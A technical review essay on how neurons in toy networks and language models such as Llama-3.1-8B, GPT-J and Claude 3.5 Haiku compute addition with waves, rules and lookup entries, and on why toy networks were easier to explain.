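The search identified the feed-forward part of layer 18 (the model has 32 layers, numbered from 0), at the last symbol of the prompt. Just before this part, swapping the starting month, day or hour worked in 93% to 99% of the tests, and swapping the offset worked in 96% to 99%. Just after it, the success rate for swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but the team could now swap the answer itself, with success rates of 85% for months, 98% for weekdays, 94% for hours and 97% for plain addition. So this part of the layer takes in the inputs separately and outputs the result.

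Plain addition is a partial exception, because swapping one of the two numbers before the layer worked only 62% to 64% of the time. Either the model stores both numbers in overlapping directions, or earlier layers have already started to combine them.

### Twenty-eight neurons

Layer 18 has about 14,000 feed-forward neurons. For each one, Feucht and colleagues calculated how much of its outgoing weight vector lies in the directions that carry the answer. They chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye from the results for addition. Only 28 neurons met it for plain addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons for the cyclic tasks were among the 28, except for one hours neuron that the team set aside.

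Each neuron's activity rises and falls regularly as the sum increases, repeating after a period of T steps, which corresponds to an angle of 2π/T per step. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Feucht and colleagues had trained linear read-outs on plain addition to recover the cosine and sine of the sum at periods from 1 to 150, and these six periods were among those the read-outs recovered reliably. Each neuron writes mainly to the cosine-sine plane for its own period, and the groups write in perpendicular directions.

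They then measured accuracy after switching off either the 28 neurons or all the others in that layer. They also reversed the sign of the 28 neurons' outputs. The figures for the cyclic tasks are for offsets within one cycle:

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Signs reversed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% | 14% |
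| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% | 0.5% |

Removing 28 of the layer's neurons (0.2%) cuts the accuracy of addition from 95% to 24%, while removing the other 99.8% leaves it at 86%. Removing the same 28 neurons also lowers accuracy from 95% to 50% on questions about weekdays that use a different template.

The 28 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The other 31 layers and attention ran normally throughout. Without the 28 neurons, the model still did far better than guessing, and it kept more than half of its accuracy on problems about hours, so some of the sum must reach the answer by another route.

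### Split and mixed neurons

To test whether these neurons multiply one number by the other, Feucht and colleagues looked at the gate and up readings separately for every combination of starting point and offset. In what they call a split neuron, one reading depends on the starting point and the other on the offset. For example, neuron 8887, which has period 5, has a high gate reading when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up reading responds when the offset has remainder 1 after division by 5. In a mixed neuron, both readings depend on both inputs.

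They count about 17 of the 28 neurons as split on the cyclic tasks, though they measured this only for hours. They call a neuron split if each of its two readings overlaps at least 50% more with the directions for one input than with those for the other. The criterion as printed doesn't require the gate and the up reading to favour different inputs, so the true number could be lower. On plain addition all 28 are mixed, which fits the finding that the two numbers are hard to separate there.

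A split neuron comes close to the ideal product. Its output is a function of a times a function of b, and if both readings are waves, the term gu/2 is the kind of product the angle-sum formula needs. The extra term adds a wave in b alone and products with the wrong frequencies. In an ideal split neuron, the wave in a + b accounts for 50% of the output's variation when the gate reading is small, and 25% when the reading is so large that SiLU behaves like ReLU. In an ideal ReLU neuron that adds its two inputs, that wave accounts for 11%.

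Mixed neurons are harder to judge because the label alone doesn't show whether they multiply. They can do so just as well, as the neuron with the readings C + S and C − S shows. But neuron 1712, which has period 2, seems to make little use of the product. Its gate reading depends equally on both inputs, while its up reading is negative for most prompts and depends only slightly on either input. It therefore works much like an ordinary neuron that applies SiLU to a sum.

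Feucht and colleagues hypothesize that multiplication explains why split neurons exist, but their ablations don't test this because they remove whole neurons. A direct test would be to replace SiLU(g)·u with gu/2 in the 28 neurons and check whether the model can still add. In a similar test, He and colleagues swapped the nonlinear function in their toy network.

### 18 + 4 on several circles

The neurons of one period produce the sum together, whatever each neuron does alone. Feucht and colleagues show this for the question of what time it will be four hours after 18:00. They draw each neuron's contribution as an arrow in the plane of its period. The neuron's outgoing weights set the arrow's direction, and its activity sets the length. The arrows add up to a vector that points towards the angle for 22.

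On a circle with period T, the number n sits at n/T of a full turn:

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 144° | 2 |
| 10 | 288° | 144° | 72° | 2 |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 36° | 2 |

The circle with period 20 contains all the information in the smaller ones, since a number's remainder on division by 20 fixes its remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10. But neighbouring numbers are only 18 degrees apart on it, and the smaller circles separate them better. Suppose each circle adds to a number's score the cosine of that number's angular distance from the sum. With the circles for 5, 10 and 20, the number 22 scores 3, and its neighbours 21 and 23 score 2.07. The circle with period 2 adds 1 to the score of 22 and subtracts 1 from those of its neighbours, which increases the lead from 0.93 to 2.93.

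The model behaves as this arithmetic suggests. Two of the 28 neurons have period 2. One is active when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two neurons, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours.

However, the four circles can't distinguish 22 from 2, because both have the same remainder on division by 20, and both 22:00 and 02:00 are possible times. The circles for 50 and 100 could separate them, but the neurons with those periods were almost inactive for this prompt. The missing information must come from elsewhere, perhaps from neurons below the threshold. Feucht and colleagues also suspect that they missed some neurons with large periods, because most of the additional mistakes with only the 28 neurons occur when both numbers are large.

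### Fourteen before February

To find the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February in later layers. The six periods all divide 100 and suit decimal numbers. Apart from 2, none of them divides 12 or 24, and none divides 7. These periods are surprising because Engels and colleagues had shown that language models store the months in a circle, and small networks trained on modular addition work on circles too. We might therefore expect the model to find the answer by moving half a turn around the circle of months.

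The model therefore performs modular addition, but with moduli largely unrelated to the calendar. Feucht and colleagues call the method base-10 addition, though it doesn't involve adding digits and carrying, as taught in school. Each circle represents the sum's remainder for its own period. For 6 + 8, the remainder is 0 on the circle with period 2 and 4 on those with periods 5 and 10.

Swaps between tasks provide the best evidence. The team took the model's state after layer 18 for a question about months and copied the part that carries the answer into its run on a plain sum. In more than 60% of cases (including those where the answer was 100 too high, such as 114), the model then gave the sum of the month's number and the offset, such as 14 for six months after August. It never named a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums gave different numbers, so the model still distinguished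 9 from 21 at this stage, although both correspond to September. In the other direction, copying the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February. These swaps worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly, and at least 40% of the time for all three cyclic tasks.

The circle of months is also missing where the addition happens. Feucht and colleagues found it at the month word's position throughout the model, but at the last symbol of the prompt they couldn't find it reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after layer 18 had computed the sum.

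Goodfire, the interpretability company that took part in the study, suggests in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* that the model works this way because it has a limited number of parameters, which leads training to favour using the same ones for related tasks. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by following these neurons through training.

The account fits weekdays less well. When Feucht and colleagues copied the state for a weekday question into a plain sum, the result was consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In another experiment, the results were most consistent with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They say they don't understand how the model numbers the days.

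In that other experiment, the team tried to steer the model by changing the position on each circle to match a different sum, then checked whether the answer changed accordingly. On average it did for all four tasks, even though the read-outs that defined the circles came only from plain addition. But the team had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and the results varied from prompt to prompt. Steering worked well when the problem was seven months after January but largely failed when it was three months after January. Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that the circles at layer 18 don't fully determine what later layers do, and Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

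The study covers one model and questions that count forwards. Feucht and colleagues didn't test questions such as which month comes four months before July, and they don't assume that other models use the same mechanism.

They also don't explain the last step, from 14 to February, where the model most often fails. For months, accuracy is 100% when the sum is at most 12, 68% when it is between 13 and 24, and 31% when it is between 25 and 36. The addition often succeeds even when the answer is wrong. When the model got a question about months wrong, such as twenty months after October, copying its state into a plain sum still produced the correct total (here 30) in 63% of cases. The model also does poorly when asked directly for a sum modulo 7, 12 or 24, and does better on questions about days, months and hours with sums in the same range. The last step is therefore probably not a general method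 for taking remainders.

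## Do language models in general add by multiplying waves?

Researchers who studied addition in other language models in 2024 and 2025 described what they found in three ways: as waves, as simple numerical rules and as entries in a lookup table. The models they studied are now old. GPT-2-XL dates from 2019, GPT-J from 2021 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku from October 2024. Anyone who analyzes how a newer model adds still has to choose among these descriptions.

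### Long waves and short waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The 48-layer model then answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. The team multiplied each layer's output by the final linear map to get a score for each possible answer. For the sum 108, most feed-forward layers gave high scores to numbers close to 108, but layer 33 gave high scores to all even numbers. Across the test questions, the scores contained strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the feed-forward layers' scores also contained waves with much longer periods.

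Long and short waves narrow down the answer in different ways. A wave with period 520 has one broad peak, so it favours every number near 108 but hardly separates 108 from 109. A wave with period 2 separates 108 from 109 but not from 208. Zhou and colleagues removed either the long or the short waves from the layers' outputs, with the boundary at a period of about 10:

| Waves removed from | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
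|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Feed-forward layers | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without the long waves from the feed-forward layers, the model still predicted the last digit but missed by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves from attention, its errors were smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly does the modular addition. In the toy networks, however, the feed-forward neurons do at least some of the modular addition at every frequency.

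The table supports a weaker conclusion about the short waves. Removing them from attention lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points and removing them from the feed-forward layers lowers it by less than 2, but removing them from both lowers it by 73. The feed-forward layers can therefore replace much of what attention supplies, and the team acknowledges that both take part.

The filter also acts only on the part of a layer's output that the final linear map would turn directly into scores for numbers. It misses waves that a feed-forward layer writes in other directions for later layers to use. Neurons could compute the last digit and a later attention head could copy it into the scores, in which case the experiment would make it look as if attention had computed the digit.

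### A helix and a missing step

Heads of this kind exist in GPT-J. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, without fine-tuning, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It described the models' representation of a number n with nine functions: n itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The paper calls this a generalised helix, because a line combined with a circle makes a helix.

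To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave it a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the state at that number's position with the helix fitted to the right number. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21. Using the model's actual state for the right number raised it by 8.34, and using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by only 3.09.

To add a and b, GPT-J first copies their waves to the last position, using attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build waves in a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn these into logits. Of the 20 most important heads, only four might help build the waves in a + b. Five others, nearly all in layers 24 to 26, read these waves from the output of earlier feed-forward layers and pass them to the logits. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, they would explain why attention seemed to do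 the modular part.

Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons, about 1% of the total, and replaced all the others with their average values. The model still solved 80% of the addition problems. They then fitted each remaining neuron's pre-activation with waves and linear terms in a, b and a + b, using 27 constants per neuron. When they replaced the real pre-activations with these fits, the model performed about 75% as well as it had with the real ones.

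The fits describe the neurons' inputs, and the model's own nonlinear function still computed their outputs. The fits show that these inputs are mainly waves in a and waves in b up to layer 18, and mainly waves in a + b from layer 19 on. No linear step can make that change, so the multiplication most likely happens in the feed-forward neurons of layers 14 to 18. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use the angle-sum formulas but say they couldn't isolate the calculation.

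They still call the method the clock. But the pizza method also starts with waves in a and b and ends with waves in a + b, so their evidence doesn't distinguish the two.

The waves in a + b accounted for less of the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B than of the other two models, and Kantamneni and Tegmark suspected that its gated layers use additional methods. Feucht and colleagues later found waves of the sum in that model too, but had to enlarge them tenfold to steer its answers. Other parts of the model's state therefore probably matter.

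### Rules and table entries

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had also examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B a few months earlier in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, along with two sizes of Llama 3, but they described the neurons quite differently. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough for correct arithmetic. The team plotted each neuron's activity over pairs of inputs and saw patterns simple enough to describe in a short sentence. One neuron, for example, is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or has a particular remainder.

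A program then compared the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly with the inputs that satisfy each rule on a list, and counted an overlap of more than 60% as a match. It matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a rule. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each raise the correct answer's score a little, rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

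Their ablations show that the neurons matter. Removing all the neurons that matched one rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Removing neurons from several applicable rules at once did much more damage than removing the same number from rules that didn't apply. The 91% is weaker evidence, because the team wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons and because a 60% overlap can leave much of a neuron's activity undescribed by the rule.

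Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59. They worked with a replacement model, in which 30 million features stand in for the feed-forward neurons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many of them respond to something that people can name. Two paths led to the answer:

- On the approximate path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92.
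- On the exact path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the approximate path can be off by up to 4 without making the answer wrong.

The feature for 6 and 9 acts like one entry in a table of last digits, and the model also uses it in text that isn't written as a sum. It was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it would if the model had looked up a different entry.

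This test is stronger evidence than the traced diagram alone because it changed the original model's output. The replacement model only approximates the original, and the team says the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Three descriptions of one neuron

All four studies separate the rough size of the answer from its last digit:

| Study | Rough size | Last digit |
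|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Waves with long periods | Waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | A line and a wave with period 100 | Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Rules for ranges | Rules for remainders |
| Lindsey and colleagues | "The sum is near 92" | "The sum ends in 5" |

For the last digit, the descriptions can all be true of the same neuron. Suppose a neuron reads three waves of the sum n, with periods 10, 5 and 2, and each wave peaks at n = 5:

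2cos(2π(n − 5)/10) + 2cos(2π(n − 5)/5) + cos(π(n − 5)).

The total depends only on the last digit of n:

| Last digit | 5 | 4 or 6 | 3 or 7 | 2 or 8 | 1 or 9 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 | 1.24 | 0 | −3.24 | 0 | −1 |

With a bias of −2 and a ReLU, the neuron outputs 3 when the sum ends in 5 and 0 otherwise. A plot of its activity would show this rule holding without exception, even though its incoming weights are made up of three waves.

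This neuron's inputs are waves in the sum, so an earlier layer must already have combined a and b. A neuron for the table entry 6 + 9 can combine them itself by adding two such totals, one that depends on a and peaks at numbers ending in 6, and one that depends on b and peaks at numbers ending in 9. If both digits match, the pre-activation is 10 before the bias, and otherwise it is at most 6.24. With a bias of −7, the output after ReLU is 3 for this pair of digits and 0 for the other 99 pairs. The neuron only adds and applies ReLU, but its output equals 3 times the product of two values, one that is 1 when a ends in 6 and 0 otherwise, and one that is 1 when b ends in 9 and 0 otherwise.

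Ten neurons like this one cover all the ways to get a last digit of 5: 0 + 5, 1 + 4, 2 + 3 and so on up to 9 + 6. Each neuron's output is a mixture of waves in ja + lb, where j and l are whole numbers. When the network adds the ten outputs, every wave with j different from l cancels, because its phases are evenly spaced across the ten neurons. The waves with j = l, which depend only on a + b, remain. Gromov's construction removes its unwanted waves in the same way, but with random phases instead of evenly spaced ones. So a lookup table for last digits does multiply waves, though it needs many more neurons than the nine-neuron network, which uses three per frequency.

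The method of Lindsey and colleagues may also favour table entries over waves. A neuron that passes on the positive half of a wave is active for about half of all inputs. A single feature that has to be inactive most of the time can't reproduce that neuron's output, but ten features, one for each last digit, can do so together. The table could therefore come partly from the replacement model.

Errors don't settle the question either. Zhou and colleagues found that all the wrong sums they collected from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 87% of those from PaLM-2, were off by a multiple of 10. They took this as a hint that these models use waves, but any method that finds the last digit of a sum separately from its size will make such errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J's wrong answers were most often 10 too low. These errors weren't significantly more common when the last digits added up to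 more than 10, so a forgotten carry is probably not the cause.

The descriptions are harder to reconcile for the size of the answer. Waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 all repeat after 100 steps, so no combination of them can tell 158 from 58 or 258. A neuron that responds only to results between 150 and 180 must also depend on longer waves or the position on a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't face this problem with inputs because their inputs stopped at 99, whereas Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 1,000 in Llama 3.

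### How to tell rules from waves

An experiment could remove a neuron and measure the damage separately for each final digit of the sum. Suppose the neuron outputs only the positive part of a single wave with period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 5. Its activity is 1 for sums ending in 5, 0.81 for those ending in 4 or 6, and 0.31 for those ending in 3 or 7. Removing it should harm performance on these sums in roughly the same proportions. If the neuron instead implements the rule "ends in 5", removing it should harm performance only on sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues compared problems inside a rule with problems outside it, which can't show whether the damage declines gradually or stops abruptly outside the rule.

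This test would still classify the three-wave neuron above as a rule, because it measures a neuron's contribution and ignores its inputs. A second experiment would compare how well the descriptions predict new cases. We could fit the important neurons in GPT-J twice, once with a few waves and once with on-off rules, using the same number of constants and only some of the digit pairs. We would then replace the neurons with each set of fits and test the model on sums with the remaining digit pairs. The fitted entries can predict the missing ones if a few waves produce the whole table, but not if every entry is independent.

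Kantamneni and Tegmark did part of this by replacing pre-activations with waves. Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons but didn't replace them with their rules, so their 91% and the 75% measure different things and we can't compare them.

The outcome would also affect whether "heuristic" is the right word. The rule that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5 is always true. A model with all the rules for last digits and a good enough estimate of size has an exact method of addition. Llama-3-8B makes mistakes, but Nikankin and colleagues found that more rules applied, on average, to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right. On the problems it got wrong, the neurons gave less total support to the correct answer. A model that added with waves of imperfect height or phase would fail in a similar way.

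### Stored waves and computed waves

Some evidence about newer models concerns only how they store numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of all the models analysed, including GPT-OSS, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. It also reports the same periods in older word embeddings, and even in counts of how often each number appears in text. A likely reason is that people write round numbers more often than nearby ones, which creates a pattern that repeats every ten numbers. The waves appear in these counts without any model doing addition, so waves in an embedding are not by themselves evidence that a model adds with them.

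Waves with period 10 and its fractions don't even guarantee that the embedding contains the last digit in a readable form. Fu and colleagues prove this with an embedding that places each number on a line at the position Ar + Bm, where r is the last digit and m is the number of tens. The total strength of these waves depends only on A. But with A = 1 and B = 3, the numbers 7, 14 and 21 are all at position 7, so the position doesn't determine their last digits.

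The same gap appears in trained networks. Fu and colleagues trained models with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text and tested whether a linear read-out could recover remainders from the embeddings. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85 for the last digit. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one symbol at a time, scored about 0, although its waves with period 10 were stronger than the transformer's. When the team replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how often each number usually appears, the transformer also scored about 0, but its waves remained.

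Fu et al. list Nanda et al. and Zhou et al. among those who had inferred modular structure from such waves. This is only partly fair, since both teams also removed waves from their networks and measured how much accuracy fell. The warning does apply to anyone who infers how a newer model adds by looking only at its embedding.

A successful read-out is better evidence, but it shows only that the information is available. Models do seem to benefit from it. The transformer trained on normal text learned to add six-digit and nine-digit numbers markedly faster than the one trained on random numbers. Zhou and colleagues had earlier trained GPT-2-small on addition from scratch. It reached 54% accuracy, but 100% in all five runs when given fixed number embeddings from a pre-trained model. Embeddings can make addition much easier to learn, but these experiments don't show what the feed-forward layers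 do with them.

How a model splits numbers into tokens can also turn ordinary addition into modular addition. The Llama 3 tokeniser gives each number up to 999 a single token and splits longer numbers into groups of three digits. In a long sum, each group of the answer is the sum of two groups and perhaps a carry, mod 1,000. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, and the embeddings learned to encode the remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. When every number fitted into one token, the addition was not modular, and the waves varied with the random seed and the training method. This may explain why Zhou and colleagues found no short waves in a GPT-2-XL that they trained from scratch on sums of single tokens. That model reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one.

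The periods also depend on the base the numbers are written in. In base 15, the embeddings held remainders mod 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, they held no readable remainders. Fu and colleagues attribute this to 16, unlike 10 and 15, not being a product of smaller numbers that share no divisor other than 1.

### Multiplication of numbers

Multiplying waves adds numbers, but this doesn't directly help a model multiply numbers, because long multiplication needs products of digits as well as sums. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer transformer that multiplies two four-digit numbers. They trained it on examples with written intermediate steps and gradually removed the steps until it gave the answer directly with 100% accuracy. The same network trained without the steps got less than 1% right.

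In the successful network, each attention head in the first layer reads one pair of digits, and the second layer collects the pairs that it needs for each digit of the answer. For the hundreds digit, for example, it collects units with hundreds, tens with tens and hundreds with units, plus the pairs that determine the carry. Bai and colleagues say the heads compute the products of these pairs, but the formula they give for a head's output is a weighted sum,

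αA + (1 − α)B,

where A depends on one digit and B on the other. If the weight α is fixed, this is a function of one digit plus a function of the other and contains no product. The multiplication must then happen in the feed-forward layers, or else α must vary with the digits. The paper doesn't establish which.

The network does store digits as waves. In its final state, the ten digits form the corners of a pentagonal prism. A wave with period 5 arranges the even digits in one pentagon and the odd digits in another, and a wave with period 2 separates the pentagons. This suits the last step, which takes a running total mod 10.

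Bai and colleagues fitted the network's patterns across the ten digits with a constant and five waves. The median R² was 0.84 for the embeddings, 0.95 for the outgoing weights of the last feed-forward layer and 0.99 for the final state. Fitting ten random values this way would give an average R² of 0.56, so the embeddings' 0.84 is less impressive than it looks. The perfect fits they report with more waves are uninformative, because a constant and nine waves can fit any ten values exactly.

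They blame the failure of ordinary training on long-range dependencies, since a digit in the middle of the answer depends on digits far apart in the input. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this and attributes the difficulty to writing the numbers in a single row. If the input is a two-dimensional outer product, a model with 321 parameters that works only on neighbouring cells can do the multiplication. But the outer product already contains the product of every pair of digits, one from each number, so this result doesn't explain how neurons could compute those products.

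## What made a full explanation possible in the toy networks, and does it hold in language models?

Researchers can now explain what input a typical neuron in the toy networks responds to, what it contributes to the output, and why these contributions add up to the right answer. In GPT-J and Llama-3.1-8B, they can identify neurons that matter for a sum, but they still give competing descriptions of what those neurons do. Language models are harder to explain partly because they are larger, but also because they only partly meet five conditions that made the toy networks unusually easy to explain, even when doing addition.

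| Condition | Toy networks | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry dictates the right basis | Yes, waves | Partly for numbers, not for text in general |
| Researchers can list every input | Yes, 12,769 pairs for p = 113 | Only for one fixed question at a time |
| One task fills the network | Yes | No |
| Neurons keep to one frequency | Mostly | Roughly, for 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B |
| The correct answer has a formula | Yes | For arithmetic, but rarely otherwise |

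### Knowing where to look

If we raise a by 1 and every answer by 1, the addition table mod p stays the same. This shift turns the cosine and sine of one frequency into mixtures of the two, never into waves of another frequency. The task therefore splits into separate pieces, one per frequency, and a mathematician could have recommended a Fourier transform before seeing the weights. The wrong basis can hide this structure. Nguyen's multiplication network seemed to use every frequency until Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent.

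Ordinary addition has a similar symmetry, so waves were a sensible guess for language models too, and the guess was right. But the symmetry allows waves of any period, so researchers had to measure which periods the models use. Most of what a language model does has no comparable symmetry. For example, replacing each word with the next one in the dictionary does not preserve the structure of English. Without such a symmetry, we have no theorem for choosing which directions in a layer to read. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) identify this as the obstacle in *The Local Interaction Basis*, writing that interpretability lacks a way to decompose activations into the features that a network computes with.

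Having a formula for the answer also helped. Because the correct output is (a + b) mod p, researchers knew that waves in a + b had to appear somewhere, and they could check each candidate mechanism against the angle-sum formulas. Some questions given to language models have formulas too, but these can mislead. Questions about months look like sums mod 12, yet Llama-3.1-8B adds in decimal first. A formula specifies what the network must output but only hints at how the network computes it, and we have no formula for the next word of a novel.

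### Listing the inputs

The Fourier analysis of the toy networks relied on running them on every possible pair of inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 symbols has about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of ten symbols, which is too many to run.

Researchers avoid this problem by fixing the wording. Feucht and colleagues could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 1 to 100 through Llama-3.1-8B. The methods used on toy networks work much the same way on such a list, but the list doesn't show what else the same neurons do. The feature for 6 + 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku also helped to predict the year of a journal volume, which a list of sums alone would not have shown.

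### One task and plenty of room

The p = 113 transformer has 128 numbers in each embedding, and its waves in a take up only about twelve directions, a cosine and a sine for each of six frequencies, so the waves can each have their own direction.

A language model has to represent far more features than the toy networks do, and many researchers think it uses superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions can't all be perpendicular, so the features interfere. For example, three features can share two dimensions with their directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first is active, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU removes the two false readings. When the first two are both active with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its strength.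 Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active at the same time.

The toy networks use all their waves on every input, because every input has a position on every circle. Even if a toy network were short of room, its waves would therefore be poor candidates for superposition. Results about how neurons combine such waves may tell us little about how neurons handle thousands of features that are usually off.

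Removing superposition would not make language models easy to explain either. In their interactive article on grokking, Pearce and colleagues remarked that working out the construction was not trivial, even though the network that generalises contains no superposition. They were also surprised that it had taken so long, since many people had been looking at about the simplest network that can be trained on the task.

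### One frequency per neuron

In the toy networks, the neuron is a natural unit of explanation because most neurons work on a single frequency. The 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B come close to this, but Feucht and colleagues chose them because they write the sum, and other neurons may mix frequencies much more.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) measures how mixed each neuron's input is in a small language model, which has 33 million parameters and writes simple stories. It uses a crosscoder, a trained dictionary that describes the activations of several layers with one shared set of features. On average, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the summed sizes of all the features' contributions to a neuron's input.

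We can calculate the same share for an ideal neuron in modular addition that reads one wave of a and one wave of b with equal heights. The larger of the two supplies two-thirds, averaged over all angles. A neuron in the story model is much less tidy by this measure.

Part of the untidiness came from the dictionary, though. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the weaker features raised the share from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. In the model's second layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron and each symbol then preserved 63% of what the full dictionary preserved, up from 10%. So researchers can make neurons look simpler by choosing the features well, but they should be careful about what they discard, because in modular addition the thing to explain is how a feature of a interacts with a feature of b.

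The paper also describes how to turn a crosscoder into a compact proof of a model's performance, which avoids writing a proof by hand for each task. The errors are still too large for a meaningful guarantee about the story model as a whole.

### How often the explanation changed

Researchers revised the explanation several times, even with all five conditions in their favour. Nanda and colleagues say in the abstract of their 2023 paper that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm. But as Yip and colleagues objected, matching the waves on either side of the feed-forward layer doesn't show how the layer converts one set into the other. For instance, approximate squares and doubled output phases would both turn waves in a and b into waves in a + b.

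It is tempting to conclude that networks which researchers call fully understood never are. The reply is that later work mostly refined the earlier accounts and left their main claims standing. This is true of some revisions and false of others:

| Earlier claim | Later finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The network turns waves in a and b into waves in a + b (Nanda and colleagues) | Later studies find the same waves and add how the neurons make them | Refined |
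| Pairs of absolute values double the angle (Zhong and colleagues) | Many neurons with doubled output phases do it together (Yip and colleagues) | Doubling confirmed, circuit replaced |
| Logits that fit the clock formula point to the clock method | A network that doubles angles can fit the clock formula better (Yip and colleagues) | Inference refuted |
| Clock and pizza are two algorithms (Zhong and colleagues) | They are one (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues) | Undecided |
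| The layer multiplies matrices (Chughtai and colleagues) | Weights built from a set of points explain both the matrices and the cosets (Wu and colleagues) | Refined |
| Modular multiplication needs every frequency | It needs few, if we count them in the exponent (Nguyen) | Refuted |

In general, claims about waves that someone had measured in the right basis held up, while claims about steps that nobody had traced through the weights either failed or held up only in outline.

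Compact proofs can show whether a new explanation refines an old one or only redescribes it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* cites the work of Wu and colleagues as a case where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. By that standard, their account is an improvement. Nobody has compared the clock, pizza and approximate-coset accounts this way, which is one reason the argument over them continues.

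*Case Study* assesses the modular-addition work against a list of validity criteria and gives it the highest grade, "Validated", within the scope of a toy model. It counts generalisation to other architectures as the only weak point. If the explanation is meant to include the neurons, I think the gap in the original account between the layer's inputs and its outputs was a more serious weakness. The waves have held up well in other toy architectures. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports them in recurrent networks, which read their input one symbol at a time, with six to eight significant frequencies per network.

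Most evidence from studies of language models is the same kind that left this gap. Kantamneni and Tegmark know roughly what GPT-J's neurons receive and what later layers read, and Feucht and colleagues know which neurons write the sum in Llama. Further work will probably confirm the measured waves but change the accounts of what happens inside the neurons.

### The same circuit behind a lookup

Researchers can study networks between the toy networks and language models by relaxing one condition at a time. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) studies a small transformer that has to look up variables as well as add. It reads a line that assigns numbers to variables, such as c = 1 and b = 17, then adds two terms mod 59, each of which may be a number or one of twelve variables. To answer b + 19, it must first look up b.

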